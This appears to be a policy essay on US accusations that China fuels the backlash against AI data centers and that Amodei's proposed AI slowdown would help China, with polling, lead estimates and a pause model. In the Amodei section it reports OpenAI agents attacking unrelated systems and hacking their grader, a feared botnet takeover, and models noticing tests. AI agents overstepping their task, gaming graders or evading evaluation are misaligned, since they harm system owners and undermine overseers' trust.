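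However, OpenAI can only see what people do with its own models. China has many good models, and a competent operator would have reason to use one that an American company can't monitor. So the poor results of these accounts are weak evidence about any operation that OpenAI missed.

FDD notes a precedent from 2022, when China ran covert accounts that posed as Texans and encouraged opposition to rare earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many weapons, so it had an interest in keeping those plants from opening. The data center accounts likewise used false names to amplify local worries about an industry in which the US competes with China.

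Investigators can fairly say that China has used this kind of influence before and that it would be strange if it had not tried again.

### State media and foreign billionaires

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's evidence on Chinese state media is different because state media publish under their own names. According to Gooden's summary, the institute documented Chinese and Russian outlets arguing against the expansion of American AI infrastructure and against export controls while their governments invested heavily in AI at home.

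The hypocrisy is real, and the coverage suggests that Beijing likes the backlash or at least finds it useful. But Beijing's preference is weak evidence that the backlash helps China, and the claim of manipulation needs some sign that the stories changed American minds. It would help to know whether the coverage came before the opposition. It would be suspicious if Chinese outlets attacked data centers in a county before any local resident did, but if they repeated what American newspapers had already reported, they were following the backlash.

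The foreign billionaires have even less to do with China. A Fox News account of the report, which the Michigan radio station WHMI carried, lists someone named Wyss among the people who did not respond to requests for comment. This is presumably Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who gives large sums to American environmental and progressive groups. A Swiss donor to an environmental group is not evidence of Chinese influence, though Americans may reasonably want to know how much Swiss money goes into their politics.

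Cotton (2026) blurred this difference. He opened by describing a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party", and two paragraphs later wrote that "foreign-funded charitable entities tied to this campaign" had reportedly put more than $2 billion into American advocacy organizations. He didn't write that the money was Chinese, but a reader who has just seen Beijing called the "ultimate paymaster" could easily assume it was.

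### The Singham network

Singham made his fortune in software, and the American groups he funds are on the far left. In August 2023, a *New York Times* investigation that Cotton cites reported that Singham worked closely with the Chinese government's media machine and financed its propaganda around the world. Singham told the newspaper that he did not take instructions from any government or political party.

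The *Times* reported that the network's money comes from Singham, whereas Cotton alleged that it comes from the Chinese government. He cited "various investigations" but named none that had found money going from Beijing to Singham. Someone who spends his own fortune on causes that please Beijing may be a propagandist without being paid by Beijing.

Prosecutors may not need to prove the payments, though. FARA exempts Americans from its definition of a foreign principal only if they are domiciled in the United States, so an American who has settled in Shanghai can count as one. If Singham told an American nonprofit to campaign against a data center, the nonprofit might have to register as his agent, even if no Chinese official knew about it. Registering would embarrass the group and could draw press coverage, but it would only establish that the group worked for Singham.

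Lyman's follow-up report of June 29 covers the network's local activities, mainly those of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party that the institute calls "the political arm of the Singham network". In *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, on a companion website, Lyman counts 21 PSL campaigns in 14 states that stalled about $23.6 billion of AI investment.

That is a large sum, but it may overstate the PSL's effect. A project can stall because of a lawsuit, a zoning vote, an electricity shortage or opposition from residents. If the PSL also protested there, attributing the whole delay to the party exaggerates its role. Opposition has stopped or delayed many projects without Marxist groups taking part. To estimate the PSL's effect, one would compare these places with similar ones where the party was not active.

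The PSL also may not have needed anyone to tell it to oppose data centers. It wants to abolish capitalism, so it was always likely to object when some of the world's richest companies put up enormous buildings next to poor neighborhoods. Gooden's letter mentions the PSL's ties to "socialist governments like Cuba and Venezuela", but neither country is competing for the lead in AI.

The Singham material comes closest to supporting the claim that opponents of data centers acted as agents of China. Singham's ties to the groups and his cooperation with Chinese state media are well documented. Nobody has published an instruction about data centers from a Chinese official to Singham, or from Singham to the groups. The grand jury and the Ways and Means Committee may find one, since they can subpoena documents and journalists can't.

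### Did China cause the backlash?

The most thorough skeptical review is *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, by the blogger Andy Masley (2026). Masley calls himself pro-market and plainly doesn't share the protesters' politics, so he isn't defending his own side. He examines reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, OpenAI, the American Energy Institute and Alethea, along with claims by the investor Kevin O'Leary. He finds that their evidence consists mostly of ineffective bot farms, some negative coverage in Chinese state media and a billionaire who funds "goofy goober fringe groups". He also doubts that the Chinese Communist Party directed the bot farms, given how their operators behaved.

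Masley accepts that groups connected with the PSL, along with many angry locals, have helped to block data centers "in one or two places". But he thinks the groups' effect is tiny compared with the backlash that American news coverage, social media and ordinary land-use disputes would have produced anyway.

He cites polls that show a large shift in opinion. In August 2025 Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, found registered voters evenly split on having a data center near them. By May 2026 only 21% were in favor and 71% were against, which implies that tens of millions of people changed their minds in nine months. Comics from a few banned ChatGPT accounts, or the campaigns of a party that most Americans have never heard of, seem unlikely to have caused this. Electricity bills and construction noise are a far more plausible explanation.

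The opposition also comes from places where Chinese-funded socialists would struggle to gain influence. Local officials in Guthrie's heavily Republican Kentucky district have been resisting data centers, according to Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. Collins (2026) reports in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment* that Republicans lead 55% of the opposition. That figure can't be very exact because the movement is loose and local, but nobody who has looked at it seems to think this is a left-wing cause.

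Still, the polls don't refute everything the investigators believe. Cotton wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, and that "common sense regulations" should protect communities. He objected to foreign adversaries exploiting those fears. In the headline of Nomani and Mizell (2026), *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, Smith and Moolenaar likewise accuse China of intensifying the opposition, which someone else may have started.

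This version of the charge is much more reasonable. A small, disciplined group can matter at a planning meeting of 40 people, even if it has no effect on a national poll. A covert foreign campaign is worth exposing even when it fails, partly because the next one may be more effective. The FBI reached a similar view of the nuclear freeze movement in the 1980s, when it found Soviet attempts to influence the movement but no Soviet control of it.

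But in his interview with NOTUS, Smith went beyond the modest version and said that nonprofits were behind the protests "because China wants to win computational dominance". No public evidence supports the claim that China's ambition is the reason for the protests, and Cotton's concession counts against it.

### Whether officials have named an AI safety group

None of the letters, subpoenas and notices described here targets an AI safety organization, nor does any other entry on ICNL's list from late March to the start of November 2026. The AI-related inquiries went to Singham's groups and to organizations that mostly campaign on climate and energy. The Centre for the Governance of AI remains the only AI safety organization known to have been the subject of an official FARA request. In that case, Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 complaint was about Britain and the European Union.

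Cotton came closest to charging that AI safety advocacy helps China. He complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI" at which two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates". They were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The description fits Xue, who, according to an account carried by WHMI, is a counselor to China's State Council and chairs its national committee on AI governance. Bessent also attacked the event, saying Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI".

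A few weeks earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, which made it easy to treat the panel and the protests as parts of one campaign. But the panel was a public event on Capitol Hill, and the speakers' jobs were not secret. Anyone who wants the US and China to agree on limits for AI eventually has to talk to Chinese experts, and the useful ones are likely to have ties to their government. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself wrote that AI safety "must be a top priority" and that the two countries may one day have to negotiate about it.

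Some requests are worded broadly enough to cover AI safety groups later. Gooden and his colleagues asked the Justice Department to check whether "any organizations" that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. Many AI safety advocates campaign for tighter export controls on chips, so an inquiry this broad into Chinese influence would include some people who support a policy that, by the institute's own account, Chinese state media oppose.

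Moolenaar, at least, has treated AI safety work as an advantage over China. In May 2025, he and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to give the government's AI Safety Institute a larger role so that it could help the United States understand, predict and prepare for China's progress in AI (House Select Committee on China, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025).

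## The September 2026 call to slow AI and the reply that it helps China

Until September 2026, the people critics accused of helping China were mostly campaigners, researchers and opponents of data centers. Then, on September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Trump wrote about traitors two days later.

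### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wanted a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

Amodei was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

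He thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Antitrust law is designed to punish competitors who make such agreements, so Amodei asked for legal protection,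 as Michael Parekh explains in *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (2026). Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

None of this would halt the training of new models. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had.

### How far the United States could slow down

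Amodei put a limit on the slowdown. As Bauschard (2026) summarizes it in *The Race to What?*, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could take up to eight extra months in total. If they took more, Chinese projects could overtake them.

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". A few days earlier, at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart, Bessent had said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). Amodei shared the administration's premise but drew a different conclusion about how to use a US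 lead.

If companies could follow Amodei's rule exactly, the claim that a slowdown would give China the lead would be false, because China could at most catch up. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, because it changes with each new model and some of the relevant work is secret. A rule that lets companies use up the whole lead also leaves no margin for error. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would give American companies more time if they slow Chinese ones.

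Bauschard accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI in its factories. This is a good objection, since a company can't slow down by the amount of its lead without deciding which lead to measure.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This criticism seems less fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control. He fears that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

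### Musk, Altman and the rest of the industry

Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had signed the pause letter in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI. He later wrote that "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be".

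Altman's distinction matters because AI progress had been accelerating. American companies could slow down by his definition and still improve their models faster than they had a year earlier. Whether China would catch up would depend on how much American companies slowed and how fast Chinese companies were moving, and Altman gave no figure.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed the idea, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared. In July, 1,134 of the companies' employees had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

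### Trump's replies

On Sunday, September 13, reporters asked Trump about the proposal at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", Stanciuc reports. This was an ordinary claim about the proposal's effect. Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who he said were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he didn't identify those forces or describe any rules he might accept.

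On Sunday Trump had been willing to consider guardrails on AI, but by Monday he was angrier. In a series of posts he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026).

In his post about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, Trump moved from arguing about the effects of a slowdown to questioning the loyalty of people who wanted one. His statement that only China was happy about it was still about who would benefit, or at least who would be pleased. But the word "conspiracy" implies that people are secretly acting together, and he went on: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" (Hampton, 2026, *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*). Calling people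 traitors implies that they meant to betray their country, whereas someone can help China by mistake.

Trump didn't allege that China had paid or instructed anyone. Hampton writes that Trump is casting opponents of AI and data centers as "agents of China". Many readers will have understood him that way, but the posts Hampton quotes don't go that far. Trump also didn't name the people he called traitors. He may have meant Amodei and Altman, people who leak from the government, protesters at planning meetings, or all of them. An accusation this vague is hard to rebut because nobody can be sure it is about them.

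It is also safer for the accuser. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality who wants to build a data center in Utah, promoted the specific claim that China was paying protesters. According to Hampton, O'Leary eventually admitted that he had no evidence for it, and two of the groups he had accused brought defamation claims against both him and Fox.

Talk of treason has no legal basis here, because the Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or giving its enemies "aid and comfort", and lawyers generally take "enemies" to mean countries with which the US is at war. But Trump also warned that he could use the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" against "BAD" actors, and on September 16 the Justice Department published its notice about unregistered foreign agents. A small nonprofit that read all this in one week had some reason to worry,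 even if no prosecutor could have charged it with anything.

If Trump did mean Amodei, it was strange to call him a traitor, because Amodei had just called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. In the same series of posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. According to Parekh, the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. That ban also helped China if anything that holds back an American AI company does.

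### The argument without the traitors

Several commentators argued that a slowdown would help China, without questioning anyone's loyalty. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump about the importance of winning. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, gives a fuller argument, with help from Chris Brose, president of the defense technology company Anduril.

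Thiessen argues that when the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more, but that AI is different because better AI helps to build better AI. If China's models became the best, they would also improve the fastest, and the United States might never catch up.

Thiessen's premise is that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, which was also one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. They disagree about whether it is more dangerous to lose control of that process or to come second in it.

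Thiessen is arguing against "a nuclear-style freeze", in the words of his subheadline, but Amodei hadn't asked for a freeze. Amodei's rule is meant to prevent the situation Thiessen fears. Still, if Thiessen is right that a lost lead can't be regained, the rule is riskier than it looks. A company that overestimated its lead by three months could not make up for the error later, so a careful government would want to end the slowdown well before the lead ran out.

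### "Go ahead and pace the frontier"

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Vice President JD Vance told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop asking for regulation. Neither man accused the companies of helping China.

If the unreleased models were that frightening, Sacks wrote to Amodei and Altman, he supported their decision to be responsible. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that if they demanded their favorite regulations as the price of slowing down, it would look like blackmail. If they didn't slow down by themselves, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules in its own favor. Vance compared the companies to people building Frankenstein's monster, and said that they shouldn't come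 to the government for regulation but should look inward and stop. (Hashim and colleagues quote both men.)

Their objection is about who should act and whether the companies are sincere. It is also hard to reconcile with the China argument. If a slower American industry would give China the lead, it would do so whether the companies slowed down voluntarily or by law. In July, Sacks had said that banning data centers was how to lose the AI race. In May 2025, Vance had worried that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. By September 2026, both were telling the leading American companies to go ahead and slow down. Perhaps they saw no risk in saying so because they expected the companies to do nothing.

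Sacks was right that a company can do some things alone, as Anthropic had just done by promising to let in evaluators, but he was mostly wrong about whether companies need permission to slow down. As Google's Sundar Pichai had suggested in 2023, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. If it agrees with them to slow down together, it risks an antitrust case, and only the government can remove that risk.

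Other critics thought that Amodei trusted the companies too much. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't police itself. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Barack Obama likewise wrote that voluntary standards from a handful of companies "won't be enough". Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whose objection did not concern China, warned that pacing would not adequately limit the long-term risk, because models increasingly notice when people are testing them.

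### The reply from Beijing

China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and described the slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", according to Linford (2026), in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*. Trump had thought the proposal would delight China, but Beijing took it as another American plan to hold China back.

It had reason to read the essay that way. Linford notes that Amodei had urged Washington to impede China. Amodei wanted Americans to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, and to keep restricting China's supply of chips. A Chinese official would see this as a plan to preserve American dominance while lecturing everyone about safety.

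Beijing also saw risks in AI. The same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six major risks from AI, including threats to the country's political regime. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, covers both the warnings and the rejection. Chen described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but didn't allege that anyone had used them against China, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Given his concern about American models, Chen might have been expected to want fewer of them.

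So each government said the slowdown would help the other. If only the two countries' relative position matters, they can't both be right. The Chinese statements are good evidence against Trump's claim that China was happy, but much weaker evidence about who would benefit, because Beijing can misjudge its interests or hide them. Beijing was also responding to a package that included export controls, and might feel differently about an American slowdown without them.

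### What Americans told pollsters

The public seemed less worried about losing the race than Trump was. In one poll, 60% wanted the country to develop AI more slowly in order to "make sure it is safe", and accepted that China might get ahead as a result (the question's words were "gets ahead of us"). Hashim and colleagues, who report this result, describe the respondents as "the electorate", but they don't name the poll's sponsor, give its sample size, or quote the alternative that the other respondents chose.

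That makes the figure hard to interpret. The question is better than most because it includes a drawback of slowing down, the same one that opponents warn about. But it is also worded as if slowing down would "make sure" AI is safe, which nobody can promise. And "gets ahead of us" could mean a slightly better chatbot or a decisive military advantage. Fewer people would probably have said yes to a slowdown that might make AI somewhat safer and might let China dominate militarily.

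Hashim and colleagues cite other polls, none of which mentions China in the wording they quote:

| What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether AI executives are "telling the truth about real dangers" | 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters think so |
| The risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Whether AI will cause mass unemployment | 80% think it somewhat or very likely |

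These answers show that people are afraid of AI and that most of them don't regard the warnings as a hoax. Equal shares of Trump and Kamala Harris voters, 17%, said that the destruction of humanity was "almost certain to happen". But someone can fear AI and still want the United States to build it first, so the answers don't measure what people would give up for a slowdown. The Gallup survey that Hampton cites doesn't measure this either. In that survey, 71% of Americans and 63% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but many of them may just not want to live near one.

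It is also unclear how much people care. AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues, roughly level with crime, according to the pollster David Shor. An opinion that 60% of people hold without much thought could change quickly if politicians spent a year telling them that a slowdown means losing to China.

Some Republicans in close races seem to have judged that the risk lay elsewhere. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI". Rogers used to chair the House Intelligence Committee, so he would be hard to portray as naive about China. Senator Susan Collins of Maine was more cautious and said the best approach would balance AI's promise with its risks. In Colorado, a political action committee that Trump funds attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers, although the reasoning in Trump's posts implies that such attacks make China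 happy.

### From October to December

Trump continued to use the language of disloyalty in October, when he announced that the White House would consider anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" an "enemy" and some of his own supporters mocked him for it, according to Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026). If he calls people enemies over vocabulary, he may not mean much by "traitors" either. That is some comfort to AI safety advocates, but officials below him can't always tell which of his posts to take seriously.

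Meanwhile the administration's policy moved toward what the companies had asked for. The White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence which, by Amodei's account, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. It also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Neither measure would make much sense if the dangers of AI were a hoax. Trump remained cheerful about AI, and on November 6, just after the midterm elections, he praised the "riches" it would bring, as Porter (2026) reports in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*.

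On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that it had taken first steps toward following the other principles voluntarily. These steps partly meet Sacks's demand that the companies go first.

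The claim that the proposals would help China applies mainly to the speed limits and the pacing, which would hold American companies back by design and wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei praised the hotline, asked for coordination with Beijing on safety and again supported export controls. He also ruled out a pause more firmly than in September, as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

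People who want more than pacing find this frustrating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei underestimates the danger of AI itself, then keeping ahead of China is worth less than he thinks, which was the Future of Life Institute's point in 2023.

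## Whether safety rules or a slowdown would help China

Trump, Thiessen and Amodei all assumed in September that slowing American AI companies would reduce the United States' lead over China. They were probably right, but how much depends on the policy. Publishing a safety plan takes a company very little time, while a one-year pause could delay it by most of a year.

### The size of the American lead

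Analysts usually measure the lead by counting the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the American model that did about as well on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models this way from 2023 to about the start of 2026. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration renamed from the AI Safety Institute in 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company released in June. The model was about as capable overall as one OpenAI had released in December, which implies a gap of six months. In hacking ability, it matched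 an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four months.

CAISI combines many tests into one overall score using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. The overall score doesn't show how much results differ between tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 came within three points of the best American results, because nearly every strong model now gets almost all of them right. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The private test is probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

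The choice of test helps explain why some people think China has almost caught up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. But these are differences in test scores, and the last few points can take a long time to gain.

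The argument resumed on July 16, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the council's Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". The American and British governments then published a test of its hacking ability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

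A reasonable estimate for the middle of 2026 is a US lead of six to eight months, though any estimate precise to the week is a guess. These tests compare only released models, and laboratories in both countries may have better ones in-house. The tests also predate the worst of the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. When AI improves faster, a seven-month lead represents more progress.

The American lead in computing power looks larger, though the figures are poor. Bauschard cites estimates that the US has more than ten times as many data centers as China, but that count ignores their size. In 2025 Epoch AI attributed about 75% of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters to the US and about 15% to China, but the database covered only perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total. The Stanford report puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China.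 Those figures exclude government money, which is a bigger source of funds in China.

Whether a slowdown would help China depends partly on computing power. A country with most of the world's AI chips can speed up again quickly afterward, and a rival short of chips may struggle to catch up in the meantime.

### Disclosure and testing rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

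The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, try to make their own models misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

None of the big AI companies seems to have published how much it spends complying with these laws. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system under the AI Act, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. But that estimate was for products such as hiring software, and predates the rules for frontier AI.

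Even a deliberately high estimate of compliance costs is small compared with investment in AI. If five leading companies each employed 100 people on compliance at $500,000 per person, they would together spend $250 million a year, less than 0.1% of the private investment in the Stanford report.

Time matters more than money in a race, and laws like SB 53 seem unlikely to shorten the United States' lead by even a month. SB 53 doesn't make a company wait for approval, and the company can publish its report on the day it releases the model. A law that required a model to pass an outside test before release would cause some delay, but the company could still use the model internally and train the next one during the test, unless the law also covered internal use, as Amodei's November proposals would.

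The objection to fifty different sets of state rules is stronger, because small requirements add up and a disclosure law could lead to a licensing law. Those are reasons to want one national standard or to oppose the later laws, but they aren't evidence that the present laws help China.

Testing can also help the United States compete. The best public measurements of Chinese models come from CAISI, a body the government set up to work on AI safety. Those measurements require staff who know how to test a frontier model.

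### China's own rules

China's rules are stricter than American ones in some respects. A 2024 technical standard describes the security assessment that a chatbot usually has to pass before public release. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. Many of these concern politics, such as subversion of state power or threats to national unity. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

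These rules are evidence against Ted Cruz's picture of a China that leaves its AI companies alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek have come within months of the leading American models while subject to pre-release approval, which no American state requires.

However, China's rules on generative AI don't cover models that companies develop without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory can train as powerful a system as it likes for its own research. Beijing's guidance on extreme risks, including loss of human control, has mostly been voluntary. A binding American limit on training or internal use would hold back American companies in a way that no known Chinese rule holds back Chinese companies.

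### A slowdown or pause by the United States alone

Suppose, for illustration, that American companies cut their rate of progress to a share *s* of normal for *T* months. Suppose also that Chinese companies normally progress at the same rate as American ones, and get a share *d* of that progress by copying them, for example by training their models on the answers of American models.

Over those *T* months, the Americans make the progress they would normally make in *sT* months. The Chinese companies' own work continues at full speed and contributes (1 − *d*)*T* months of progress. The copied part slows down along with the Americans and contributes only *dsT*. Subtracting the American progress from the Chinese total, the lead shrinks by about

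(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*T* months.

| American policy | No copying (*d* = 0) | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild slowdown: 80% of normal speed for 12 months | 2.4 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Full pause for 6 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| Full pause for 12 months | 12 months | 8.4 months | 6 months |

If the United States led China by seven months, a year of mild slowdown would shrink that lead by at most about a third. A six-month pause would leave the United States barely ahead if China copied nothing, and four months ahead if half of China's progress came from copying. A year's pause would put China ahead unless copying accounted for more than about 42% of its progress. The claim that a unilateral pause would hand China the lead is therefore roughly right for a long pause, but wrong for a mild slowdown of about a year.

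Nobody knows the value of *d*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If the accusation is correct, copying is common, but the figures don't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

The value of *s* under a real policy is also hard to estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a rule Amodei supports, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. The group's median estimate is that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. If 30% of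 China's progress came from copying, the United States would lose about 1.4 months of its lead by the first milestone and 2.5 to 3.5 by the second. Those losses are a substantial part of seven months, though Lifland warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

By contrast, the group estimates that delaying a model's main training run by six weeks, while research continued, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Its staff think this is slightly too low, but it shows that a delay can be much longer than the setback it causes.

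The formula leaves out several things, which don't all bias it in the same direction. It treats *d* as fixed, although a follower finds less to copy as it gets closer and nothing once it has caught up, so the formula makes long pauses look better than they would be. It also assumes steady progress. If AI is speeding up AI research, as Thiessen argues, losing the lead at the wrong moment could do much more harm than losing the same number of months would have in 2023.

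However, American companies would still have their chips after a pause, and probably a stock of untried ideas, so they could recover some of the lost ground. China might also slow down in response, or lack the chips to keep up its normal pace. The formula also leaves out the reason for slowing down, which is to make a disaster less likely.

### How dangerous it would be to fall behind

The case for protecting the lead is strongest if safety advocates are right about how powerful AI will become. A country with much better AI could find weaknesses in another country's networks faster than their owners could fix them, and might design better weapons and produce them more cheaply. If AI also improves itself, a small lead could become permanent. If China held that lead, the Chinese Communist Party would have the best tools in the world for surveillance and censorship at home and for putting pressure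 on Taiwan.

Safety is also an argument for keeping the American lead. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software to exploit a security flaw, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and remove whatever safeguards it has. If the best model in the world were Chinese and open-weight, American testing rules would do little to protect Americans from it. I can't see a good answer to this that doesn't involve China in some way, and many people who want strict AI rules accept the point.

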